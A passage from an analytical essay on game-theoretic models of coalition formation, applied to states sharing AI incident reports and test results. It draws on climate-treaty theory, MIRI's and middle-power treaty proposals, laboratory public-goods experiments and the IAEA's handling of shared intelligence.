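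With a hundred countries and the same costs, the formulas still give three signatories, who now achieve only about 0.1% of the possible gain. The possible gain grows roughly with the cube of the number of countries, while the stable coalition stays the same size. The remaining members can punish a country for leaving only by cutting less themselves, and they will do this only as far as it suits them. When each member is a small part of the whole, the punishment is small, and a country saves more by leaving than it loses.

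The figure of three depends on the choice of cost and benefit functions. With other functions, the FAO report finds stable coalitions ranging from no countries to all of them. But when there are many countries, nearly all of them sign only if full cooperation would be hardly better than acting alone, a pattern that seems more robust than any particular coalition size.

Models that treat countries as identical also can't show which should join first. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) lets countries differ and follows a coalition step by step. At each step, a country joins or leaves if that raises its payoff, and the country with the most to gain is the most likely to move. In the paper's example, pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. When leaving is free, every path ends with a coalition of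 two harmed countries, including the few paths on which all four briefly belong.

Grabisch and colleagues add a penalty for leaving, in money or reputation. Country 4 loses 1.42 by belonging to the full coalition, so a penalty of at least that much can keep all four countries together. But the full coalition forms only if country 4 starts it, which has a 19% chance. If a harmed country starts, another joins it and growth stops, because nobody else gains by entering and the penalty only discourages leaving. The 19% figure means little, since it depends on a convention that counts a lone starter's whole normal payoff as a gain from starting.

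The other three could instead pay country 4 to be a member. Full cooperation gains each of them 1.84, so together they can easily cover its loss. But the paper's figures imply that, once the three have split the payment evenly, each would be about 0.40 better off if it left while the others stayed. Payments alone therefore don't keep the coalition together, but they lower the exit cost needed to do so from 1.42 to 0.40.

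Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, similarly argues that for treaties in general, compensating payments alone hardly change how much cooperation a treaty can sustain if nobody outside can enforce it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, rich countries agreed to pay poor ones to take part, and the difficulty then was ensuring that the rich countries paid. In the same way, states that offer a newcomer computing power in return for incident reports would need a reason to keep supplying it after they have read the reports.

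### A club that shares reports

Unlike pollution cuts, shared reports can be a club good, but each new member is one more place from which a secret can leak. The earlier example of a club treated that risk as part of a fixed cost. In the following illustration, which also uses invented numbers, it grows with the membership. A member of a group of $n$ states gets

$$b(n-1) - c - L\left[1-(1-q)^{n-1}\right].$$

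$b$ is the value of each partner's reports, $c$ is the fixed cost of taking part, $L$ is the loss if the state's own information leaks, and $q$ is the chance that any one partner leaks it. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one partner leaks it. Let $b = 1$, $c = 2$, $L = 10$ and $q = 0.05$.

In a group of four, each member receives reports worth 3 but gives up 2 to take part and expects to lose 1.43 through leaks, so it is about 0.4 worse off than with no group. In a group of five, each member gains $4 - 2 - 1.85$, or about 0.15. The fifth state is therefore the first to benefit from joining. Groups smaller than five fall apart, and once a group reaches five, every further state has a reason to join. The two stable outcomes are therefore that no state shares or that all of them do.

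If half the information spills over to outsiders, a state that stays out receives $0.5(n-1)$ without sharing anything, and the sixteenth state is the first to do better by joining. Below sixteen members, free riding destroys clubs that would benefit all their members. In a club of ten, for example, each member is 3.3 better off than it would be with no club, but a member that left would get 4.5 from the other nine's spillover.

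Existing members must also decide whether admitting another state benefits them. Suppose four states already share, perhaps because an older alliance has covered their fixed costs. Admitting a fifth raises the chance of a leak from about 14% to 19%, which raises each member's expected loss by about 0.43. Each member gains 1 if the newcomer's reports are as good as its own, but the members would refuse a state whose reports were worth less than 0.43 to each of them. They would also refuse a state with equally good reports if it had more than about a 12% chance of leaking theirs.

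In the cartel and pollution models, anyone who wants to join may do so. But a sharing club can be stable simply because its members refuse to admit outsiders who want to join. The American and British institutes are more or less in this position.

Oddly, under this formula a large club should be less selective than a small one. Each member of a club of fifteen loses only 0.24 when one more joins, because the secret has quite likely leaked already. The formula gives this result because it treats every leak as total and equally harmful. A government that minds a newspaper story much less than a copy in a rival's hands would still care who the sixteenth member was.

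### Getting past the threshold

A club that is too small to attract the next member can change the rewards for joining. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposes that members agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 a ton, and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would bring in most countries as long as the agreed carbon price was no higher than $50 a ton. Without penalties, he finds, only coalitions that cut emissions very little are stable.

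In the sharing illustration, a penalty can offset spillover. If each member imposes a penalty worth 0.5 on a state that stays out, the penalties exactly cancel the value of the free information that state receives, so the fifth state, rather than the sixteenth, is again the first to gain from joining. The penalty could be a tariff or exclusion from a members' benefit, such as early access to safety tests or to computing power.

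Nordhaus adds the condition that members must be able to exclude or punish outsiders without much harm to themselves. Members lose almost nothing by keeping a model's test results from outsiders. Withholding a warning about a dangerous flaw could hurt them, because an attacker may use an outsider's unpatched computers against them. Exclusion should therefore work best for capability data and worst for urgent incident warnings.

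Barrett points out that sanctions against outsiders also make every country prefer to join a treaty if enough others do. The economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther have applied this idea of *tipping* to climate negotiations. If a few well-chosen states join, they can make joining worthwhile for another state, which makes it worthwhile for the next, until nearly all have joined.

If states have different costs, such a chain can start without penalties. Suppose that outsiders get nothing, as in one version of the illustration, and that one state will share whatever the others do. A state with a fixed cost of 0.4 gains by joining it. A state with a cost of 1 can then join those two, one with a cost of 1.5 can join the three, and an ordinary state with a cost of 2 can join the four. If the third state's cost had been 1.2 instead of 1, the chain would have stopped at two members. In that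 case, a small subsidy to the third state would do more than a large one to a state further along. But the organisers would have to know each state's costs to identify which one to subsidise, and a state that hopes for a subsidy has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

A club can also remove the risk of joining early by adopting a *minimum participation rule*, under which the agreement binds no one until a set number of states have joined. In the illustration, with a threshold of five and no spillover, the first state to sign need not share anything until four others have signed, so it loses nothing by going first.

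If half the information spills over, the rule can also keep members from leaving. Suppose the threshold is ten and exactly ten states have signed. A state that leaves ends the agreement and gets nothing, so it prefers to stay and keep its 3.3. But an eleventh state would get about 4 by joining and 5 by staying out, so it doesn't join, and membership stops at ten.

The threat works only if members would stop sharing when one leaves. If one of the ten left, the other nine could keep sharing and get 2.6 each, which is better than nothing, so a state might leave expecting them to continue. The FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a treaty with a stronger threat. If a country violates the treaty and the signatories can't agree on a remedy, any one of them can give notice, and the whole agreement ends nine months later. One angry member could therefore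 carry out the threat, although it would lose from doing so too.

All these methods aim to add members, but a larger group may share less. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, look at the standards, order and speed with which groups admit states. They argue for starting with the states that want the deepest cooperation and admitting others later. Suppose five states would like to share at levels 9, 8, 4, 3 and 2 out of 10, and members set the level by majority vote. If all five found the group together, they settle on 4. If the keenest two start it and then admit the third, the level can stay at 8, provided the third state would rather share that much than stay out. Admitting the last two immediately afterward would lower the level to 4, so the founders do better to wait until those states want to share more.

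China has taken the opposite approach with its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Any sovereign state may join, and 29 signed the founding agreement in July 2026. WAICO began without a budget mechanism or binding standards, according to *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, an opinion article in Daily Sabah. It is young and may still develop either. But if its members vote on how much sensitive information to share, they'll probably settle on less than a few close allies would.

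### A coalition led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, track AI chips and pool intelligence about hidden projects. The plan covers much more than information sharing, but it describes in unusual detail how the two founders would recruit other countries.

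Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted AI development, it might take about six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. If both the United States and China halted, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. Each state that stays out also adds to the burden on members, who have to monitor it.

MIRI expects this cost to deter small countries most, because it is large relative to their economies and their intelligence services are smaller. It therefore wants the founders to do much of the early monitoring and richer members to help pay poorer members' costs. In the illustration, this lowers $c$ for states that join later. Members could also use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. Outsiders would be unable to buy advanced chips, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services.

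The plan thus has both the exclusive benefits and the penalties of a club, and the penalties could be severe. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all AI processors. A coalition that included the Netherlands and Taiwan could cut off outsiders' supply of chips without much help from other countries, whereas tariffs on ordinary goods, like those in Nordhaus's plan, need the support of many importing countries. This advantage will shrink if other countries learn to make good chips or if training needs fewer of them, and MIRI gives this as a reason to start soon.

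The treaty would also make leaving difficult. A state that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and it would still face sanctions or sabotage if it then raced to build ASI. MIRI's *Summary* mentions a right to carry out narrow military operations against ASI facilities if other methods fail. In the model of Grabisch and colleagues, an exit cost can hold together a large coalition that would otherwise shrink to a pair. But these terms would also give governments a reason not to sign, especially the doubtful ones that the coalition most needs to attract.

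MIRI's plan also addresses the worry that newcomers will weaken the rules. The United States and China would form an executive council that could admit other powerful states but would stay small while ordinary membership grew. Ordinary members would get the benefits of the treaty without a vote on how strict it should be. Some governments will find that hard to accept, especially if they must give sensitive information to a body they have no seat on.

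It is harder to explain why the two founders would agree. In Nordhaus's simple model, countries of different sizes pair off, the largest with the second largest, and Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States might be an example. But no country in that model fears its partner's strength. The United States and China do fear each other's progress in AI, and inspectors might see the kind of secrets that, in Coe and Vaynman's theory, can make any deal impossible. Scher and colleagues accept that checking compliance could leak sensitive information, and write that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

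### A coalition that starts without them

Another proposal would have middle powers begin on their own. These countries, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, have some influence over AI but can't match either superpower. They would sign a treaty to limit dangerous AI research, restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders, and raise the penalties together whenever an outsider crossed an agreed line. The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

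This combines a minimum participation rule with a club with penalties. Until the threshold is reached, a government can show that it is willing to join without yet having to provoke Washington or Beijing. After that, the hope is for tipping, in which each new member makes staying out worse for the rest, until one superpower sees that it can weaken the other by joining and the last holdout is left to face the rest of the world alone.

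Output and population don't measure how much a coalition can harm an outsider, though they are easy to count. A group with a fifth of the world economy but none of the companies that supply chip factories would be able to impose only a weak penalty, while a smaller group that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea might be able to impose a strong one. A threshold based on control of the chip supply chain would fit the theory better.

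A critic's more serious objection is that the plan assumes members will bear retaliation together, while the United States can deal with them one at a time and make it attractive for each to leave early. China can do the same.

In the sharing illustration, a rival might have to pay very little to break up a small club. In a club of five whose reports don't reach outsiders, each member gains only 0.15 by belonging. If a rival offers one member slightly more than that, the whole club breaks up, because the other four would then lose about 0.4 each by staying, so they leave without being paid. A club of ten is much harder to break up. The rival has to offer more than 3.3 to the first member and more than 2.6 to the second, and it spends about 10 in total before the last four leave. A treaty that takes effect as soon as joining becomes worthwhile is therefore most fragile on its first day. A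 higher threshold would make the treaty harder to break up but would take longer to reach.

The proposal accepts that this is a good point and that its first version did not address it. It suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect, but relies mostly on members' conviction. It argues that a government that joined for superficial reasons might be easy to tempt away, but not one that expects even the best outcome of a race to ASI to leave its country under the control of a single superpower.

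Heavier penalties would make defection less attractive, but they would also give a government that expects pressure another reason not to sign. Conviction doesn't have this drawback, and it has the same effect as a much larger $b$. But a coalition of convinced governments needs enough members to reach its threshold, and a change of government can remove one at any time.

The United States seems willing to make partners choose between AI coalitions. The State Department drafted a letter warning 35 governments that they can't belong to both an American-led coalition on AI and China's WAICO, according to a Reuters report relayed in Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form the letter would go out. The draft covers any initiative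 whose expectations conflict with American ones, so it could also apply to a coalition of middle powers.

Some advice to middle powers would make it easier to draw them away from a coalition one by one. Under a plan from the research organisation Forethought, they would support the United States against China in return for continued access to the best AI, while keeping China as a believable alternative. If Washington refused, they would be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. For a single country, this may well be a better deal than joining a small coalition that angers both superpowers. But if every country reasons this way, the coalition never reaches its threshold. The threat to switch suppliers would also be stronger if several countries made it together, so they might gain from a bargaining bloc even if they had no wish to restrict AI.

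The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* relies on benefits more than penalties. It proposes that the European Union and other middle powers share the cost of developing their own advanced AI. Members would then lose something by leaving, and a superpower could less easily threaten to cut off their access. But the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, so for some years a superpower might be able to promise a defector better models than the club offers.

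A coalition that only exchanged incident reports would require much less of its members, and a superpower would have less reason to break it up. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for governments to report serious AI incidents to one another, among other measures, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. The United States and China did not sign. In 2024, companies and laboratories in those two countries released 73 cutting-edge models and the rest of the world released 13, by the European Council on Foreign Relations' count. A coalition without them would therefore mostly report what foreign models had done inside its members' borders, and would not include the states best placed to know why those incidents happened.

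## Laboratory experiments on sharing and joining

Most models of coalitions assume that a player joins whenever it would gain by joining. Experimenters can test this assumption by having volunteers play similar games for real money. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, they can tell when a player turns down a profitable deal. Only a few of these experiments involve information. In many of the others, players pay into a common fund, which resembles supplying reports that everyone can use.

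### Lenders who can pool their files

In *The emergence of information sharing in credit markets*, Brown and Zehnder (2010) tested Pagano and Jappelli's predictions that lenders share information about borrowers when borrowers move around, and are reluctant to when they fear competition. In the experiment, borrowers sometimes switched location at random and so met lenders who didn't know them.

As predicted, lenders shared significantly more often when they knew less about the borrowers they faced, and less often when competition was stronger. But in a 2008 version of the paper, Brown and Zehnder call the impact of competition second-order. Where lenders could fail to coordinate, because each might hold back if it expected the others to, the lack of information about borrowers drove sharing.

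This suggests that a stream of unfamiliar buyers might be enough to get offices that license chip exports to start exchanging files, even between countries whose exporters compete. But the experiment compares the two effects only over the range the experimenters chose, and lenders could lose only some profit. It provides little evidence about whether countries would share test results when doing so could lose them a military lead.

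Experimenters have also tested unravelling, in which outsiders treat silence as bad news and so push almost everyone to disclose. In the laboratory it often stops early, partly because receivers are too optimistic about what silent senders are hiding. In the earlier example with grades from 0 to 10, suppose outsiders always rate the silent states one point above their true average. A state is then indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when its grade equals half that grade plus one. This happens at 2, so every state below 2 stays silent even though disclosure is free. Governments that give each other the benefit of the doubt may therefore learn less about each other's AI incidents.

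### Institutions that bind their members

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) examines whether people will set up an institution that stops its members from free riding when outsiders can still do so. Four players each start a round with 20 points and can put any number of them into a common fund. In one version, each point in the fund returns 0.4 points to every player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each point while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In the other version, the return is 0.65.

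Before contributing, players say whether they are willing to join an institution whose members must contribute everything they have. They learn how many others volunteered, and then the volunteers vote on whether to form it. A single "no" vote blocks it. If it forms, its members split a cost of 2 points. The table shows what each player earns if outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members | Member, return 0.4 | Outsider, return 0.4 | Member, return 0.65 | Outsider, return 0.65 |
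|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

At the lower return, an institution of three should be stable. Each member earns more than 20, and none can profit by leaving, because the remaining two would earn only 15 and so would vote the institution down. The fourth player prefers to stay outside and earn 44. At the higher return, the same reasoning gives an institution of two. This is close to Barrett's argument that treaties attract few members.

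The experiment, at the University of Amsterdam, had 164 participants, about half of them in control groups that could not form an institution. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds. When at least one player volunteered, an institution formed 43% of the time at the lower return and 61% at the higher. All four players were members in 83% of the institutions formed at the lower return and 68% of those formed at the higher. The theory correctly predicted the smallest size that players would accept, since very few institutions were smaller, but it wrongly predicted that institutions would grow no larger.

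Players often voted down institutions that are stable in theory. When exactly three players volunteered at the lower return, they formed the institution only 23% of the time, although each gave up 3.3 points by refusing. When all four volunteered, they formed it 69% of the time, and 94% of the time in the last five rounds. At the higher return, three volunteers formed it 37% of the time, although each gave up more than 18 points by refusing.

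Kosfeld and colleagues explain this by a dislike of unfairness. In a three-member institution at the lower return, the outsider ends up about 20.7 points ahead of each member. The other two members earn the same as the first, so the other three players are ahead of that member by an average of 6.9 points. Suppose a member's satisfaction falls by $\alpha$ for each point of this average. The member would then prefer no institution if $6.9\alpha$ exceeds the 3.3 points gained from having one, or $\alpha$ is above about 0.48. At the higher return, a member gives up so much more by refusing that $\alpha$ would have to be several times as large, which fits the lower rate of refusal.

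The players also don't seem to have aimed for a small institution and formed a larger one by mistake. Among those who volunteered, the average estimate of the chance that all four would volunteer was above 60%.

Fairness may not be the whole explanation, though. The same four people met for 20 rounds, so a volunteer could refuse a three-member institution to pressure the fourth player into joining. Refusing loses the volunteer 3.3 points now, but each later round with all four is worth 8.2 points more than a round with three, so a selfish player might take the risk.

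The voting rule may also make players look more stubborn than they were. If three volunteers each independently vote "yes" 61% of the time, all three agree to it in only 23% of cases. The result is therefore consistent with most volunteers accepting an outsider's free ride and a minority blocking it.

Contributions were still higher on average when groups had the option of forming an institution. At the lower return, they averaged 10.6 points out of 20, compared with 5.0 in the control groups. At the higher return, they averaged 14.1, compared with 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance. When groups in the higher-return version failed to form an institution, contributions averaged only 8.5 points. This might mean that a failed attempt reduces voluntary cooperation, which would be a reason for governments not to rush into a treaty that could collapse. But the groups that failed may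 have been less cooperative to begin with, and the statistical evidence is marginal.

Kosfeld and colleagues see a possible parallel in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, said he did not think the treaty would succeed without it. He was doubting that the treaty would work at least as much as he was complaining that it was unfair. A coalition on AI that left out the United States and China would probably be criticized as both ineffective and unfair.

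### Setting the threshold

A demanding minimum participation rule limits free riding but lets a few refusals block an agreement, so a weaker rule might produce more agreements. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) tested this in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* with 196 participants, mostly students, in Hamburg. They used the game with a return of 0.4, groups of four and ten rounds, but the institution was free and took effect automatically once enough players had joined, without a vote among the volunteers.

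| Members required | Rounds with four members | Rounds with three members | Rounds with any institution | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 57% | – | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three | 9% | 35% | 44% | 9.3 |
| Four, then at least three if that fails | 35% | 18% | 53% | 12.4 |

The weaker rule made no statistically significant difference to how often institutions formed, but contributions were clearly lower when three members were enough from the start.

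Players seem to have responded to the weaker rule by relying on others to join, which cancelled the advantage of needing fewer members. As a rough calculation, suppose that all players joined independently with the same probability. Under the rule requiring four members, that probability would have to be about 87% to give the observed 57%. Under the rule requiring three, it would be about 58%, which implies four members in 11% of rounds and three in 33%, close to what happened.

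Even the free riders gained nothing from the weaker rule. Players who stayed out under it earned 27.1 points on average, while the average player under the strict rule earned 28.2, a difference that was not significant. A free rider does very well when three others join, but that often didn't happen.

Gerber and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against Kosfeld and colleagues, because many groups tolerated an outsider. They estimate that at most a third of their players strongly disliked unequal outcomes. The two experiments may disagree less than this suggests, because a minority of objectors could account for both results. In Amsterdam, one volunteer who objected could block an institution of three, whereas in Hamburg the objector could be the player who stayed out while the other three went ahead.

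Players in Hamburg also showed signs of resentment. They were less likely to join after a round in which three members had contributed and an outsider had benefited without contributing. Three-member institutions also formed less often as a fallback than when the rule allowed them from the start, perhaps because the first failure had shown that someone meant to free ride.

The strict rule did well partly because the groups were small. If each player joins 87% of the time, all four members of a group will join in 57% of cases, but all ten members of a larger group will join in only 25%. For a larger coalition, the two-step rule may be a better guide. Contributions under it were not significantly different from those under the strict rule, and one refusal didn't end the attempt. Governments could likewise agree beforehand to seek everyone they want first, and to accept a smaller number if that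 fails.

Some agreements can achieve their full benefit without everyone joining. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), 72 participants played in groups of six and voted on how many members a coalition needed to take effect. Each player started with 10 points and gave up all of them by joining a coalition that took effect. In the basic version, each member's contribution gave every player 4.5 points, so a coalition of all six left each player with 27. In another version, contributions after the third added nothing. A coalition of three then left each member with 13.5 points and each outsider with 23.5, while a coalition of six left everyone with 13.5.

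If players cared only about their own earnings, they would vote for a threshold of six in the basic version and three in the other, and these coalitions would form. This prediction was fairly accurate when all six players were needed. Groups chose a threshold of six 72% of the time and almost always met it, and some coalition formed in 85% of rounds. When three players were enough, a coalition formed in only 47.5% of rounds. Groups chose a threshold of three about half the time and met it in fewer than half of those cases.

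Most of these failures were deliberate. Players could see how many others had joined or declined, so they knew when the coalition depended on them. In 29 of the 31 rounds in which a threshold of three failed, somebody refused to join although the coalition couldn't form without them. These players gave up 3.5 points so that others would not get 23.5. In 18 of the 29 rounds, the player who refused had voted for that threshold. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that these players wanted three others to form the coalition.

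In about a quarter of the rounds where three members were enough, the group chose a threshold of six. The group then earned 30 points less than it would have with a coalition of three, and members were no better off, but nobody could free ride. The experiment had only twelve groups, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but the gap between the two versions is large.

Reports on AI may often resemble the version in which three contributions are enough, since a fourth set of tests may add little once three institutes have tested the same model thoroughly. Letting the other states read the results without testing anything would take the least work, but the three might resent doing all of it. They could ask the others to contribute something different, such as money or customs records, instead of more tests.

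In all these games with a common fund, outsiders receive the full benefit of what members supply. If a club shares its reports only among its members, outsiders benefit less and members have less reason to resent them, so the club might avoid many of these refusals.

### From students to governments

A student decides alone, but a government may need the agreement of its intelligence agency, its trade ministry and its leader. If each of the three would agree 87% of the time, independently of the others, the government as a whole would agree 66% of the time. Four such governments would all agree only 19% of the time, compared with 57% for four students who each agree 87% of the time. In practice a leader can overrule a ministry, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty, but unanimity is probably harder to achieve among governments than the Hamburg results suggest.

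Students can also learn by trial and error with less risk than governments can. Someone who regretted joining could stay out of the next round and start it with a new 20 points. The Amsterdam groups became much better at forming full institutions over 20 rounds, partly, it seems, because early mistakes did little lasting harm. If a government shares a secret testing method and it leaks, the government can't make it secret again. States could gain experience more safely by sharing information they could bear to lose, although they might then learn little about whether their partners can protect anything more valuable.

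The players couldn't use their winnings to attack each other. At the stakes used in most rounds, those who refused to let an outsider earn more gave up a few points, apparently out of annoyance or as a bargaining tactic. A state has a better reason to care about the gap if a rival could turn it into military strength. It might refuse an exchange that gives it 3 and its rival 20 even if it has no interest in fairness. The experiments therefore probably understate how often hostile states would reject a profitable but unequal deal, and are a better guide to sharing among friendly governments.

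Finally, the players knew exactly what a contribution was worth. In some of McEvoy and colleagues' groups, half the players earned 5 points from each contribution and the other half earned 4. The players could see this difference, and coalitions formed about as often as when everyone earned the same. But a government can't be sure what a partner's incident reports are worth until it has read them, and it may not know how useful its own would be to others.

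This uncertainty also makes it easier to cheat. A state that joins a sharing agreement can hand over only its least useful reports and still count as a member, because its partners can't easily check what it has kept back. In the main Amsterdam experiment, members couldn't hold back, because the rules committed each member's full 20 points automatically. In an additional version, members could hold back but faced a penalty if they did. Players learned more slowly in that version, but the results were otherwise similar.

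## Statistical studies of governments that reported or stayed silent

Researchers cannot randomly assign governments to share or withhold secrets, so they compare what governments did before and after something changed the risks or rewards of sharing. Useful records exist for hidden nuclear facilities, where a state usually knows about someone else's wrongdoing, and for disease outbreaks, where a state has bad news about itself.

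### Intelligence for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't using civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. Its inspectors can visit a site to find out whether an accusation is true, but national intelligence agencies are better at spotting the first signs of a hidden plant. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, calls their strengths complementary. American analysts suspected around 1987 that North Korea was building a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, but the IAEA didn't start inspections there until 1992, according to Albright, in *Presentations by David Albright*. Once inspectors get in, they need to know where to look, and a state that tells them may reveal its intelligence sources and methods.

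*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019), examines whether the IAEA could obtain more of this intelligence by keeping secrets better. Their book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), attributes the harm in the disclosure dilemma to targets who learn how a state watches them and change their behaviour. They report that after the United States published its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the Director of Central Intelligence circulated an assessment concluding that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

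In an invented example, a state would gain 5 by going public but lose 8 from its targets' reaction, so it stays silent. It could remove the details that point to its source, which would reduce the loss to 2. But other governments would then have to rely on its word alone, and the gain might fall to 1. Now suppose that inspectors can study the full evidence in private and announce only their conclusion. If other governments trust the inspectors, the state might gain 4 and lose 2 from the risk that the evidence leaks, so it would be better off sharing.

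The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia faced this problem in the 1990s. When Germany released photographs taken by drones, Serbian leaders realised what the drones could see, then destroyed mass graves and scattered the evidence. The United States had helped to set up and fund the tribunal but held back intelligence that linked top leaders to atrocities. The tribunal then adopted rules to protect confidential information, held more hearings behind closed doors and let prosecutors use intelligence as a lead to other evidence. Carnegie and Carson recount that American officials disclosed more through these channels, which helped prosecutors to indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević. The rules may not fully explain the increase, because NATO was at war with Yugoslavia by the time Milošević was indicted in 1999, which gave Washington a stronger reason to help.

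After the 1991 Gulf War, when it became clear that Iraq had hidden a huge weapons programme from its inspectors, the IAEA began to rely more on information from others and set up a system to process, evaluate and protect it, according to Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*. Carnegie and Carson write that such a system may require staff to sort documents by sensitivity, follow separate access rules for each grade, lock up paper and encrypt files, with penalties for leaking. They find that protection at the IAEA is often surprisingly robust. By their count, almost half of all international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information.

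To test their theory, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. Their replication data include files from the CIA, the IAEA and several archives. They found that after the IAEA strengthened its protection of shared intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

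Since there is only one IAEA, this evidence depends heavily on comparing earlier years with later ones, and much else changed in the early 1990s. The end of the Cold War made it easier for the United States to assemble coalitions against violators. Inspectors also gained new powers. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from an American national laboratory, traces the Additional Protocol, which widened inspectors' access to sites and information, to nearly simultaneous events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. States might have given the IAEA more intelligence simply because the agency could now do more with it.

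Carnegie and Carson consider the end of the Cold War as an alternative explanation. They also separate US allies from other countries. Washington has less to gain by incriminating a friend, so if better protection matters, it should mainly increase sharing about countries that are not allies. But the end of the Cold War could have produced the same pattern if Washington turned its attention to countries such as Iraq and North Korea just as the IAEA improved its security. They also support their theory by combining statistics with interviews and archival research on trade disputes, war crimes and foreign investment, so their case doesn't rest entirely on what happened at the IAEA after 1991.

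A harder problem is that nobody can count the secrets that states never shared. Suppose that states give inspectors 5 tips in the years before a reform and 15 in the years after. The increase doesn't show that they became more willing to share, because they may have had 20 relevant secrets in the earlier period and 60 in the later one, and so shared a quarter of them both times. Declassified files fill part of the gap, but researchers can include only the silences that governments have since revealed. Carnegie and Carson describe how American officials in 1978 had clear indications that Pakistan had misled them about its secret weapons programme, and kept quiet even though they recognised that publicity would help other countries to act against it.

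The fall in suspected facilities is also hard to interpret. States may have built fewer because they expected inspectors to hear of them. Inspectors may instead have cleared up false suspicions, or states may have become better at hiding them. The finding that states shared more is probably more reliable, because documents and interviews can show why officials decided to share.

Carnegie and Carson concede that their solution has drawbacks. A state with good intelligence can influence whom the inspectors investigate by reporting a rival's reactor and saying nothing about a friend's. The public also sees less of the evidence. Carson said on a University of Chicago podcast (2020) that secrecy harms the public even when a government is hiding information from someone else, because the public can't use that information to judge its leaders. Carson would release most secrets much sooner than the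 United States does now.

Britain's cyber security agency played a role similar to the IAEA's when it vouched for the American encryption discovery. But Britain is a close ally of the United States and not a neutral judge, so a government outside the Five Eyes might want confirmation from a body that it helps to run.

### Intelligence that may be wrong or slanted

A body that vets evidence in secret must do it well, because outsiders can't check its work. Hibbs points out that states protect their methods by degrading photographs before handing them over, which makes the photographs harder to authenticate. In 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that intelligence that appeared to show renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine. In 2011, his successor, Yukiya Amano, judged intelligence on Iran to be authentic and published the findings. In both cases, the agency's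 credibility depended heavily on one person's judgement.

Someone may also leak evidence to influence policy. In 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme gave the Associated Press a document with calculations of a weapon's explosive yield. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably already seen it and discussed whether it was real. The leak supported an accusation Russia and Iran were already making. Russian diplomats called the IAEA's new approach "intelligence-driven" and worried bad information could give the United States and its allies an excuse to interfere. Iran's ambassador said Western countries wanted access to the national security secrets of weaker states.

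These critics had interests of their own, but a state can mislead inspectors even if everything it sends them is true. If only one side supplies evidence, inspectors will spend more time investigating that side's enemies. Acton accepts that sharing is risky for both inspectors and intelligence agencies, but considers it critical for verifying arms control agreements.

The IAEA can send inspectors to a suspicious building. An AI safety institute warned about a foreign model could repeat the test if it had access to the model, but with only the other government's summary, it could do little more than decide whom to believe. Those who supply information also worry about leaks. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*, 2019), Carson said that the Trump administration must have reduced confidence in America's ability to keep secrets, citing the president's own slips and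 the likelihood of leaks by unhappy officials.

### Violations that governments choose to hide

A state that wants others to obey a rule sometimes keeps quiet about a violation even though disclosure would not expose its sources. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that publicity can cause more violations. If governments learn that many others break a rule, they expect less disgrace for breaking it themselves. If a government learns that its neighbour is building a nuclear weapon, it may also want one.

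In their model, a state that enforces the rule discovers a violation and decides whether to publish it. It gains from each state that obeys and loses a little if it hides the violation. Suppose the gain is 1 per state and the loss is 0.1. With one violator and one neighbour, the enforcer's payoffs are as follows.

| | The violator would give in if exposed | The violator would not give in |
|---|---|---|
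| **The neighbour would obey anyway** | Publish 2, hide 0.9 | Publish 1, hide 0.9 |
| **The neighbour would copy a known violator** | Publish 2, hide 0.9 | Publish 0, hide 0.9 |

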